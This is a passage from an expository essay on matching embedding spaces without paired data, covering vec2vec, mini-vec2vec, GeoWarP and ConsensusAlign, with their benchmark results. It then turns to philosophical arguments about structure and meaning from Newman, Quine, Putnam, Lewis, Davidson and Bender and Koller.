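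The method needs a lot of text. With a million GTR embeddings, accuracy from GTE to GTR was 0.92 using 500,000 GTE embeddings, 0.85 using 100,000, 0.81 using 50,000 and 0.01 using 10,000. Even with 10,000, the correct passage ranked 1,462nd on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance, so the map had learned something about the general subject of a text.

### Why cosine similarity stays high on medical records

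The researchers then applied the maps they had trained on Wikipedia passages to other kinds of text. On 800 tweets, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 1.00. The table shows the results for 8,192 patient records, with top-1 accuracy followed by the average cosine between each translation and its correct target.

| From | To Granite | To GTR | To GTE | To Stella | To E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | – | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.13 / 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.84 |
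| GTR | 0.51 / 0.78 | – | 0.12 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.72 | 0.01 / 0.82 |
| GTE | 0.09 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.69 | – | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.54 / 0.86 |
| Stella | 0.14 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.91 | – | 0.51 / 0.85 |
| E5 | 0.21 / 0.78 | 0.01 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.87 | 0.46 / 0.75 | – |

Accuracy varies from 0.01 to 1.00, while cosine similarity never falls below 0.66. For translations from GTR to E5, switching from Wikipedia passages to patient records lowered cosine similarity only from 0.83 to 0.82, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.01.

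The cosine can be high without any knowledge of individual texts, because all of a model's embeddings share a large component. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and their average has length 0.7. Using the direction of that average as the answer for every text would then give an average cosine of 0.7. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) estimates that the average makes up about 30% to 70% of an embedding's length in these models.

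Patient records probably resemble one another even more than Wikipedia passages do. In translation from Granite to E5, a baseline that averaged many of the true target embeddings reached a cosine of 0.93, although its matching was no better than chance. Vec2vec had a lower cosine of 0.84, but it ranked the correct record 361st on average, compared with 3,938th for the baseline. A high cosine therefore shows at most that a translation is in the right region. The ranks are better evidence, and in most directions they suggest a coarse alignment that can narrow down the candidates but not identify the record.

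The medical records were distinct enough to tell apart, since GTE and E5 vectors matched with an accuracy of 0.98 in both directions without any translation. After translation with vec2vec, accuracy fell to 0.54 from GTE to E5 and 0.60 from E5 to GTE. The learned maps evidently lost details that distinguish one record from another, perhaps because those details hardly mattered for the Wikipedia passages used in training.

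### How the best run was chosen

Adversarial training depends heavily on the random starting values, so Jha and colleagues trained from several starts and reported the best run. To measure this effect, they trained 15 maps between two models with a common origin and 15 between unrelated models. In the first group, 14 runs reached an accuracy of at least 0.80 and the other reached 0.72. In the second group, only three runs reached 0.80 within the fixed training time.

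The paper gives no rule for recognising the best run without pairs. Its measure for these runs, top-1 accuracy, requires knowing which embeddings belong to the same text, so choosing the best run may have used paired data even though training did not. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs will include at least one good map about 89% of the time, but someone with only the stolen database would still have to tell it from the failures. Conneau's group and Hoshen and Wolf solved this problem for words by checking how close the mapped words were to real ones. A similar check might work here, but the high cosines on medical records are a reason to test it first.

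The instability also weakens the evidence from the ablations, experiments that removed one component at a time. From GTE to GTR, the full method had an accuracy of 0.91. Accuracy fell to 0.00 without the similarity loss, cycle consistency, or the discriminators for latent vectors, and also with untuned training settings. Jha and colleagues conclude that every component is critical. But most runs of the full method between unrelated models also fell short, and the paper doesn't report how many runs each ablation had, so some of the zeros may come from unlucky runs.

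### Matching topics before texts

Dar replaced adversarial training with a simpler procedure, mini-vec2vec, that resembles the methods for words. Individual texts have no counterparts on the other side, but recurring topics should. The program subtracts the average embedding from each side, scales all vectors to length 1, and divides each cloud into 20 clusters. It then looks for the matching π of the cluster centres that maximises

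Σ S_ij S′_π(i)π(j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of clusters i and j, S_ij is the cosine between two centres on one side, and S′ contains the corresponding cosines on the other. The sum is large if centres that are similar on one side correspond to centres that are similar on the other. The program can't try every matching, so it starts from a random one, exchanges partners as long as the score improves, and keeps the best result of 30 such attempts.

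A single clustering often gives a poor matching, so the program repeats the whole process 30 times. It then describes each text by its 600 cosines with the matched centres. These are the relative representations of Moschella and Maiorca's group, with matched cluster centres in place of known pairs. Correct matchings make the descriptions of corresponding texts more similar, while mistakes tend to differ between repetitions. The program pairs each source text with the average of the 50 target texts whose descriptions are most similar, then uses a Procrustes step to compute a first map from these artificial pairs.

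The program then refines the map in two ways. First, it maps a sample of 10,000 texts, pairs each with the average of its 50 nearest target embeddings, applies the Procrustes step again, and averages the new map with the old one. It repeats this up to 100 times. Second, it divides the source texts into 500 clusters, uses their mapped centres as the starting points for clustering the target texts, and fits the map once more to the resulting pairs of centres. Because an average of rotations is usually not a rotation, the final map is linear but only approximately orthogonal.

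With just under 26,000 passages per side, mini-vec2vec scored between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions. It improved most on vec2vec's weakest results, from 0.82 to 0.96 for E5 to GTR and from 0.84 to 0.98 for GTR to E5. So when vec2vec collapsed with 10,000 embeddings on one side, the cause may have been the demands of adversarial training more than a lack of information in the data. Each mini-vec2vec run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec usually needed one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar ran the method three times for each direction and got nearly identical results.

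GTR and GTE were the exception. With 20 clusters the program often produced a worse map for this pair, so Dar used 30, which made such failures rarer. Even the worse maps had an accuracy of about 0.90. This adjustment raises a milder version of the question about vec2vec, because someone without pairs might not have noticed that 20 clusters were too few.

The average cosine between translations and their targets was 0.49 to 0.71, lower than for vec2vec, although the matching was as good or better. Much of the difference in cosine comes from removing the average embedding. Unrelated texts then have a cosine near 0, so a translation with a cosine of 0.5 to its target is still closer to that target than to nearly any other text.

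The success of a single linear map supports the claim that these text models have similar enough geometries for a near-rotation to connect them. Vec2vec learned a separate latent space for each pair of models, and mini-vec2vec doesn't need one, so the results don't show that a single latent space fits all the models. This limits how far they support the strong Platonic hypothesis.

### The rerun of October 2026

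*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, which adapts mini-vec2vec for images and text, compared the methods again on the same five text models. It tested ten directions of translation with 250,000 passages per side and five random seeds, and reported the average over all runs because picking the best run would require pairs. It measured FOSCTTM, the average fraction of candidates that are closer to the translation than the true match is. A perfect translator scores 0 and a random one about 0.5.

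Vec2vec averaged 0.41, which puts the correct passage at about 3,350th place out of 8,192. It was at or near chance in five of the ten directions. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003, so on average two or three wrong passages were closer than the right one. Most of that error came from translating from GTR to GTE, where the average rank was 20.6 and varied greatly between runs.

Averaging over all runs explains only part of the gap between the original vec2vec results and the rerun. In the rerun, vec2vec scored between 0.14 and 0.31 even for models with a common origin, where 14 of 15 original runs had succeeded. The smaller samples may have contributed, or the training settings may have suited the new data less well. Either way, the rerun is good evidence that vec2vec is hard to use reliably, but weak evidence about whether the models share enough structure, because mini-vec2vec aligned the same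 models almost perfectly.

The results again depended mostly on the starting point. In a separate comparison on GTR and GTE, without refinement, the first guesses used for words by VecMap and by Hoshen and Wolf both scored 0.50, no better than chance (lower is better). Matching cluster centres as Dar does scored 0.07 to 0.08, and a better search for the matching of centres lowered this to below 0.001. With the better search, repeating the clustering also reduced the score, from an average of 0.103 with a single repetition to 0.0003 with 30.

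Matching was near-perfect even though the text models' geometries differed. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* compared the models on known pairs and found an average CKA of 0.66, with only about a third of each text's ten nearest neighbours shared between models. Two models can give a passage different nearest neighbours and still place it in nearly the same position relative to the whole collection.

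### What the two sides had in common

These experiments removed the pairs but kept much else the same. Both models encoded English passages from the same collection, so each topic was about equally common on both sides. The five main models have similar training objectives, which reward similar vectors for related texts, and they presumably learned from overlapping material. Three of them also started from the same language model. The strong Platonic hypothesis assumes a common objective and modality but allows different training data, which the experiments did not vary systematically.

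Results with CLIP suggest that a model's training objective may affect how well its embeddings translate. CLIP learned to match captions with images. Jha and colleagues used it to encode the same Wikipedia passages as the other models. Translation accuracy was 0.72 from CLIP to Granite and 0.61 from CLIP to Stella, but only 0.35 and 0.31 in the opposite directions. Between CLIP and either GTE or E5, it was at most 0.01. The cause is unclear because CLIP also differs from the text models in its data and architecture, and some of the failures may come from unstable training.

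The tests on tweets and medical records changed the kind of text only after training, and for both models at once. None of these experiments fitted a map using different kinds of text for the two models. With word vectors, that mismatch often reduced the accuracy of unsupervised matching to practically zero. A model trained only on technical text and one trained on ordinary text would have this mismatch from the start.

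## Can images and text be matched without captions?

Unlike two text models, an image model and a text model take different kinds of input, so matching photographs and sentences without captions has to rely on how the things they show or describe relate to one another. Before this problem came up for neural networks, cognitive scientists worked on the similar problem of how to tell that two people have the same concept if their other beliefs differ.

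The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the view that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. Suppose John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan thinks they grow from spores. If every belief about mushrooms contributes to the concept's meaning, John and Joan don't have the same concept of a mushroom. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) replied that concepts can correspond without being identical, as long as they play equivalent roles in their systems. They wrote a program, ABSURDIST, that finds these correspondences using only the distances between concepts within each system.

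For every concept q in one system and x in the other, the program stores a number C(q, x) between 0 and 1, which says how strongly the two seem to correspond. All these numbers start near 0.5. With n concepts on each side, the support for matching q with x is

R(q, x) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ e^(−|D(q,r) − D(x,y)|) C(r, y),

where D is the distance within a system and the sum runs over all other concepts r and y. If q is 7 away from r and x is 7 away from y, the pair (r, y) adds its full strength to the sum. If x is 8 away from y, it adds only 37% of it. Support raises C(q, x), while rival pairs that match q or x with something else lower it. Pairs that gain strength then count for more in the next round.

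Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points in a plane and slightly shifted copies of them. With 0.3% noise, it recovered every correspondence in fewer than half of the trials with three points, in 74% with five, and in 92% with fifteen. More points allow far more wrong matchings, but each extra point adds distances that a wrong matching would have to fit. Matching these nearly exact copies is much easier than matching the concepts of two people.

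In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) looked for the same effect in real data. They took word vectors trained on web text and also made vectors for the contents of about 9 million photographs and 2 million sound clips, based on which labels occur together. For each proposed matching between two systems, they computed the rank correlation between the similarities in one and the corresponding similarities in the other. They sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy to test whether more accurate matchings score higher.

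For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and score rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding a third system also helped, mainly when there were few concepts, and so did choosing the words that children learn earliest. Roads and Love suggest that children may learn some words early because those words have distinctive relations to one another.

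These correlations don't show that the highest-scoring matching is correct. A search picks the highest-scoring of all possible matchings, and random samples will rarely include the most misleading ones. Roads and Love found wrong matchings that scored higher than the correct one, and they left the search to future work. They also found that exchanging two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument. A search guided by this score should therefore match groups correctly more easily than it matches the individual concepts within them.

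### Matching whole classes of images

The first large study to carry out such a search with modern image and language models was by Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They averaged the embeddings of all the images in a class, such as cats, and the embeddings of several short texts naming that class. If X contains the distances between the image averages and Y the distances between the text averages, the task is to find the matching π that minimises

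Σ (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

over all classes i and j. This is a quadratic assignment problem, so called because each term depends on two choices at once, the partner of i and the partner of j. The score is the same as in the four-word example.

Ten classes allow 3.6 million matchings, so a computer can check them all. With the image model DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions, the best-scoring matching was right for 80% of the classes in the image collection CIFAR-10. It was right for all ten in CINIC-10, which has the same classes but was tested with higher-resolution images. Random matching would get 10% right on average. In a separate comparison, the best-scoring matching was entirely correct, but two common approximate methods stopped at worse-scoring matchings and got only 34% and 38% of the classes right.

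Schnaus and colleagues also obtained high accuracy for many sets of up to about 40 classes, but they used the true matching to select, from 100 classes, the sets whose distances agreed best. This shows that images and text represent some large sets of concepts similarly, but no one could select the sets this way without already knowing the true matching.

The class averages rely on human labels too, because someone had to sort the images first. To avoid this, the researchers grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters by their embeddings and matched the cluster centres with the class names. The resulting classifier labelled up to 51.1% of images correctly.

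Some of the structure that images and text share is simple. Schnaus and colleagues found that agreement between image and text similarities fell steadily as they shuffled more of the captions in a set of photographs. This happened even when they represented the images with untrained networks or raw pixels, although the agreement was weaker than with trained networks. They suggest that this agreement arises because related things often appear against similar backgrounds, such as green landscapes behind animals.

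### How GeoWarP aligns images and captions

Matching individual images is harder, because an image may have no exact counterpart in the text. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, a later paper also led by Schnaus, introduced a method called GeoWarP for this case. It builds on mini-vec2vec, which matches topics before texts, and on Wasserstein Procrustes. In the main experiment, the images came from one half of MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the captions came from the other half. After centring the embeddings and scaling them to length 1, the program works as follows:

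1. It draws 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random, divides each sample into 30 clusters, and looks for the matching of cluster centres with the highest CKA. This is another quadratic assignment problem, but a small one.
2. It repeats this 30 times with new samples, which gives 900 matched pairs of centres (a, b).
3. It scores each image x and caption y by the average of (x · a)(y · b) over these pairs. The score is high if x and y are similar to the same matched centres. Within blocks of 10,000, it finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, then fits a first map with a Procrustes step.
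4. It draws new samples of 10,000, pairs them one to one using the current map, and applies the Procrustes step again. It does this 100 times.

Strictly speaking, every pair in steps 3 and 4 is wrong, because none of the captions describes any of the images. At best, a photograph of a skier is paired with a caption about another skier. These pairs can still give a good map if their errors partly cancel, as they did for word vectors.

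The accuracy of the match depends a lot on the first guess. For DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the first three steps gave an average error of 0.076, and the fourth reduced it to 0.020. With one round of clustering instead of 30, the error before refinement was 0.148. VecMap's first guess gave an error of 0.472, and Hoshen and Wolf's gave 0.265.

### What coarse alignment means in practice

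The error here is again FOSCTTM (0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For n test images and their captions,

FOSCTTM = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ (number of captions closer to mapped image i than its own caption).

Unlike top-1 accuracy, FOSCTTM reflects how near the top the right caption ranks, which makes it useful for measuring coarse alignment. But even with a small value, many wrong captions can rank above the right one.

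Across 21 combinations of seven image models and three text models, GeoWarP had a mean FOSCTTM of 0.154. Mini-vec2vec had 0.223, and vec2vec was generally close to chance. With 40,504 test images, 0.154 means that, on average, about 6,200 wrong captions were closer to an image than the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, has a score of 0.0006, or about 24 wrong captions.

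GeoWarP's alignment is coarse, but it can still identify broad categories. In zero-shot classification, the program maps an image into the text space and picks the closest class description. Averaged over the model combinations, it picked the right class for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 classes each, the right class was among the top five 30.1% and 26.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. When both methods used the same two models on CIFAR-10, GeoWarP reached 69.1% and the earlier method of matching cluster centres reached 37.3%, although GeoWarP had learned its map from other images.

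When the images came from MS COCO and the text came from a separate collection of paragraph-long descriptions, the mean FOSCTTM rose to 0.236. Most of this increase came from Qwen3-8B when the researchers prompted it to imagine what the scene in a caption would look like and averaged its internal representations of the answer. This method helps with short captions, perhaps because it fills in details that they leave out, but it works badly with long ones. The other two text models gave classification accuracies close to those with MS COCO captions, which is good evidence that GeoWarP doesn't depend on recovering a hidden pairing.

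The coarseness fits the finding by Koepke's group that image and text models agree best on a few broad directions. But the mean of 0.154 includes some combinations of models that were aligned well and others that were hardly aligned at all.

### The value of a few pairs

Goldstone and Rogosky had found in simulations that relations within a system and outside information work better together than either does alone. If GeoWarP is given some known pairs, it also compares how similar each cluster centre is to the known images or captions when it matches centres. In the Procrustes steps, it gives the known pairs together about the same total weight as all the guessed ones.

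The experiment with pairs again used DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B. With up to 20 pairs, the best competing method's error was 14 to 28 times GeoWarP's. The ratio fell to 5.4 with 50 pairs and 3.2 with 100, and with 1,000 pairs an ordinary Procrustes step nearly matched GeoWarP. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with no pairs, and one never matched it.

The researchers also used the alignment to generate pictures from captions. They trained an image generator on images alone and used GeoWarP to turn each caption into an image embedding for the generator. A second program answered caption-based questions about the pictures. For MS COCO captions, it answered 59% correctly when the alignment used no image-caption pairs, 62% with one pair and 69% with 100. A system trained on tens of millions of pairs scored 85%.

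MPNet, the text model in that test, had learned from sentence pairs that included MS COCO captions. If two captions of the same photograph counted as a pair, which seems likely, the model had indirectly learned something about which descriptions fit the same image. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Contriever, a text model that had not learned from those captions. With Contriever, the method scored 44% without image-text pairs, 63% with ten and 65% with 100. It still worked, but it benefited more from the first few pairs than it had with MPNet.

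### Why pooling several models helps

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, tested the same 21 combinations of models with five random seeds each. They counted a fit as a failure if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05. GeoWarP failed in 68 of 105 fits. Their own method, ConsensusAlign, published in November 2026, failed in none.

ConsensusAlign exploits a kind of pairing that costs nothing. Nobody needs captions to run seven image models on the same photographs, or three text models on the same sentences. For each photograph, the program joins the seven embeddings into one long vector, then uses principal component analysis to shorten it to 768 numbers. It does the same for the sentences. GeoWarP then finds a single map C between the two pooled spaces. Because the program knows which embeddings belong to the same photograph, it can compute a map Q from any one image model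 into the image pool with an ordinary Procrustes step. It computes a map R for each text model in the same way. The complete map from an image model to a text model is

W = Q C Rᵀ.

New images therefore need only one image model, even though all seven helped to find the map.

Pooling works like averaging several measurements of the same quantity. When vectors are joined end to end, their dot products add up, so the similarity between two photographs in the pool is the average of their similarities in the seven models, apart from a small loss from the shortening. The peculiarities of single models partly cancel, and what the models have in common remains. Yin and colleagues prove that, before shortening, the pool's CKA with any other set of similarities is at least a weighted average of its members' CKAs. The two pools had a CKA of 0.73, while pairs of one image model and one text model ranged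 from 0.48 to 0.68. Roads and Love had seen a similar effect after adding noise to their image vectors, when using several noisy versions together made the correct matching stand out more clearly again.

The pooled search is also easier. With a single round of clustering, it failed in 3 of 105 fits, while separate searches failed in 58 of 63. The table compares the methods on MS COCO. The last two columns, averaged over 12 of the 21 combinations, show zero-shot classification accuracy on ten image collections and how often the top-ranked caption was correct for images from another collection, Flickr30k.

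| Method | Mean FOSCTTM | Failed fits | Classification (%) | Correct caption first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2vec | 0.4782 | 105 of 105 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Mini-vec2vec | 0.2304 | 102 of 105 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| GeoWarP | 0.1457 | 68 of 105 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.0099 | 0 of 105 | 19.6 | 22.0 |
| Procrustes step with 41,391 known pairs | 0.0036 | 0 of 105 | 24.7 | 36.0 |

ConsensusAlign comes much closer than GeoWarP to matching individual images with their captions, but a FOSCTTM of 0.0099 still means that about 400 wrong captions rank ahead of the right one. The lack of pairs seems to be only part of the reason, because even with more than 41,000 true pairs, an orthogonal map ranked the correct caption first for only 36% of images (last row). For one difficult combination of models, pooling without any pairs gave a lower error (0.0198) than GeoWarP with 1,000 pairs (0.0227).

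Adding more models to the pool does not always help. In a larger pool of 11 image models and 13 text models, two versions of the image model MAE represented the photographs so differently that some fits collapsed. Giving less weight to models that disagreed with the rest prevented this. The amount of data matters too. Pooled fits failed on two collections of detailed descriptions, with about 8,000 and 15,000 images, but succeeded when the researchers combined these with a third collection or reused the map C from MS COCO.

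Pooling also worked for sentences in English and Chinese, using five text models for each language and separate halves of a collection of TED talks. It ranked the correct Chinese sentence first for 89.5% of English sentences, compared with 92.9% for a map fitted to known pairs.

### Checking a match without pairs

Someone without pairs needs a way to tell whether an alignment has worked. CKA predicts GeoWarP's success fairly well, accounting for 73% of the variation in FOSCTTM across models and captioned collections, but computing it requires pairs. GeoWarP maximises the average cosine similarity between mapped images and their assigned captions, which can be computed without pairs. Like the similar score that Conneau's group used for words, this average can be high even when the map is wrong.

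Yin's group checked how often this score was misleading by comparing GeoWarP's failed maps with the corresponding maps from ConsensusAlign. In 48 failures, GeoWarP's map was clearly better than chance. The ConsensusAlign map scored higher in 44 of these, so GeoWarP had missed a better solution. In another 17 failures, GeoWarP's map was close to chance, and the ConsensusAlign map scored higher in only two. In the other 15, searching longer for a high score would not have led to ConsensusAlign's better map.

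They therefore propose a test based on agreement between models. To check a map between one image model and one text model, the program fits a separate map for each of the 12 pairs that include neither model. It averages the similarities these maps give for a sample of images and captions, then uses the averages to find the best one-to-one pairing. The agreement is the share of images to which the map being tested assigns the same caption as this pairing does. Many of the 12 maps may be poor, but if their mistakes differ, the average can still be informative.

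Among 161 maps for MS COCO, 124 of which had failed, a randomly chosen successful map had higher agreement than a randomly chosen failed one 97.4% of the time. For GeoWarP's own score, the figure was 87.3%. But it is hard to say how much agreement is enough. A threshold chosen using MS COCO's true pairs correctly separated good and bad maps between English and Chinese, but rejected 13 of 20 good maps on a combined set of image descriptions. The test would also miss a mistake shared by most of the models, for instance if the geometry made it easy to swap the same two groups of images.

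The test did detect the clearest failures, where agreement was close to zero. ConsensusAlign did no better than chance at matching X-rays and other medical images to their captions (FOSCTTM 0.51) or molecules to their descriptions (0.52). For molecules, a map fitted to known pairs reached 0.056, so a fairly good map existed, but the score computed without pairs was higher for the wrong maps. Pooling therefore does not guarantee success outside everyday photographs, even if the text describes the same kind of item.

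### Who chose the photographs and the words

People chose both the photographs and the words in these experiments. In the main MS COCO experiments, the images and captions also came from random halves of the same collection, so skiing, for example, should be about equally common in both. As with word vectors, this makes the two distributions much easier to match.

Using captions from another collection relaxes this condition only a little, since those captions also describe photographs in detail. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that much web text does not describe visual scenes and may share less structure with images. Neither GeoWarP nor ConsensusAlign has been shown to align photographs with texts such as novels or legal documents.

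Roads and Love used ordinary web text, but most of their image vectors came from human category labels. They also checked with a network that had learned from pixels without labels, and the correct matching still stood out fairly well. But the pictures came from ImageNet, where people had already sorted them into named classes. The image models in the later experiments also learned without captions that skiers resemble other skiers, but from pictures that people had chosen to take.

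## Does a matching structure amount to a shared meaning?

A program that paired every photograph with its caption would have matched two structures, but philosophers disagree about what that would achieve. Some argue that structure is too weak to determine a particular matching. Others accept the matching but deny that it gives the items a meaning or shows that the two sides mean the same thing. Most of these arguments predate the methods described so far, and it isn't always obvious which claim an argument counts against.

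### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. We can infer, for example, that the causes of high and low notes form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

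Newman first defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. Neither the dots nor the lines have to resemble what they represent.

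Suppose someone says that Portugal, Spain, France and Belgium form a ring, in which each country is related to exactly two others. If the relation is sharing a border, the statement is false, because the four countries form a chain. But if the statement is only that some relation puts them in a ring, it must be true, because the list of pairs Portugal–Spain, Spain–France, France–Belgium and Belgium–Portugal counts as a relation. We then learn from the statement only that there are four countries. Newman objected that the knowledge of the world that Russell describes is of this kind, because any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has the right number of members.

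Russell might have insisted on a real relation instead of an arbitrary list. Newman answered that real relations of the required shape are easy to find once the objects have names. For example, alphabetical order also puts the four countries in a ring if the last name counts as next to the first. Newman's own example uses letters from different alphabets. To exclude such trivial relations, Russell would have to know more about the true relation than which objects it connects. Newman concluded that Russell had to give up the view that we know only structure and claim direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as events happening near each other.

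Alignment programs avoid Newman's objection because they start with a definite relation, such as the cosine between two vectors or how often two words occur together, and compute it by the same rule on both sides. The two resulting tables need not agree, and for distant languages they often agree badly. Newman allowed that statements about the structure set up by a "given, definite, relation" can be informative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, adds that knowing the structure of the relations between objects, without knowing which objects they are, is far from trivial. An unlabelled table of distances provides this kind of knowledge.

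Some philosophers defend structural views of science in a similar way. In *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, Bueno and Meier (2019) adapt an idea from Carnap and restrict the relations to real, physical ones that people can experience. They accept that this makes their view no longer purely structural. Carnap's railway map relies on a similar restriction, since its lines stand for track. Others restrict the relations to natural ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), William Demopoulos objected that theories can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural.

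That objection matters less for alignment, because the relation only has to be fixed before anyone compares the two sides and doesn't need a special place in nature. If researchers try many distance measures, layers and flexible maps and report the best agreement, a milder form of Newman's problem returns, because some choice will probably make the structures look alike.

### Quine's rabbits

Newman's objection concerns which relation a structure describes, while the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine questioned which objects a word refers to. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say yes to the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. In a passage from *Word and Object* (1960) quoted in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, he points out that the word might refer to rabbits, brief stages in the lives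 of rabbits, or undetached parts of rabbits. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so the speakers' answers don't show which one the word refers to.

The linguist can't settle what "gavagai" refers to by pointing twice and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The linguist would first have to translate "the same as", and someone who thinks "gavagai" refers to rabbit stages can translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded that neither the reference of a word nor the meaning of a sentence is ever determinate.

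Roads and Love present their alignment of images and words as an answer to Quine, but they start from an easier version of his puzzle, in which "gavagai" might also mean the rabbit's ears, the colour of its fur or the grass it is eating. A concept's relations to other concepts can rule these out. Other animals have ears, and grass often appears without rabbits, so the words for ears and grass have different neighbours from the word for rabbit. The same method can't rule out rabbit stages, the brief temporal parts of a rabbit, because they occur wherever rabbits do.

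A translator has little reason to worry about this doubt. If the program matches "gavagai" with "rabbit", the match is as good as any dictionary entry. Quine thought the English word was open to the same doubt, so the translation loses nothing.

Quine's claim about sentences looks more threatening. He held that two complete translations of a language could fit all the evidence and still disagree. With a fixed table of distances, two matchings fit equally well when the table has a symmetry, as in the rectangle of four concepts, and one can check for symmetry. A unique best matching would not refute Quine, because his evidence was the situations in which speakers agree to a sentence. His general argument also doesn't show that two real sets of embeddings will have several equally good matchings.

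### Putnam's permutation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that fixing whether each sentence is true would still not fix what its words refer to. A simple version of his argument pairs every cat with a cherry and every mat with a tree. It then reinterprets "cat" to refer to the cherries, "mat" to refer to the trees, and "is on" to hold between a cherry and a tree whenever the cat paired with the cherry is on the mat paired with the tree. "A cat is on a mat" is still true in the same circumstances as before, but it is now about cherries and trees. One can reinterpret all the other words of a language in the same way. Putnam's own version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out, leaves "is on" unchanged and lets the new meanings of the nouns vary from one possible situation to another.

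Putnam's argument resembles the problem of symmetry, but a symmetry exists only if the layout is regular. Putnam swaps the objects and redefines the relations to fit, which works for any structure, however irregular. Proving that a set of embeddings has no symmetry therefore doesn't rule out his argument. But because the argument depends on redefining the relations, it can't cause errors in an alignment program, which compares two tables of numbers that are already fixed. If cats and cherries were swapped in only one table, the distances would no longer match.

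In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) starts from a case in which a description fixes what a name refers to. A detective says that one person committed certain murders and calls that person Jack the Ripper. The name refers to whoever fits the description, because the other words already have meanings. This method fails if someone uses it to give every word its meaning at once. The whole theory then amounts only to the claim that there are some things, related somehow, that make it true, and this holds for nearly any world with enough things in it. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

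Lewis concludes that something besides our descriptions must limit what words can refer to. Putnam's standard answer to such proposals was that they are just more theory. If someone says that words refer to whatever causes people to use them, the words in that statement, including "causes", are themselves open to reinterpretation. Lewis replies that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires an interpretation to respect the actual causes rather than to make a sentence about causes come out true. That requirement holds whether or not anyone can describe the causes without begging the question.

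Lewis favours naturalness as the limit, an idea he takes from G. H. Merrill. Classes whose boundaries follow objective similarities in nature are better candidates for reference. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, green things are worse than either, and "grue" things are worse still. In the version Ramidi and Scharp use, something is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. The correct interpretation balances choosing natural referents against making what people say true.

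If Lewis is right, reference depends on something that a table of relations between words doesn't contain. Ramidi and Scharp also point out that many ordinary words might be like "grue" when defined in terms of whatever is fundamental, so a concept that humans share isn't necessarily natural.

### Davidson's principle of charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson proposed that an interpreter should assume speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* treats these assumptions as two principles of charity. If translating "gavagai" as "lion" would make the speakers wrong nearly every time they used the word, the interpreter should look for another translation.

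The principle of charity can't rule out Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" as referring to cherries, because his scheme keeps every true sentence true. Davidson accepted this and held that reference is inscrutable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought rival interpretations would always remain and no objective criterion could decide between them.

Charity is still useful in practice for finding a correspondence. Goldwasser's group uses a numerical form of it in their theory of whale translation, where they choose the most plausible translation. Plausibility can break ties between matchings that fit the structure equally well.

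### Symbol grounding and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Harnad pointed out that codebreakers can decipher unknown languages because they already have a first language and experience of the world. He proposed solving the problem by connecting some of the symbols to perception.

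Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, as Ramidi and Scharp retell it, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages until it can imitate either person. Then an islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never encountered coconuts or catapults, and Bender and Koller argue that it can't understand the message. They conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

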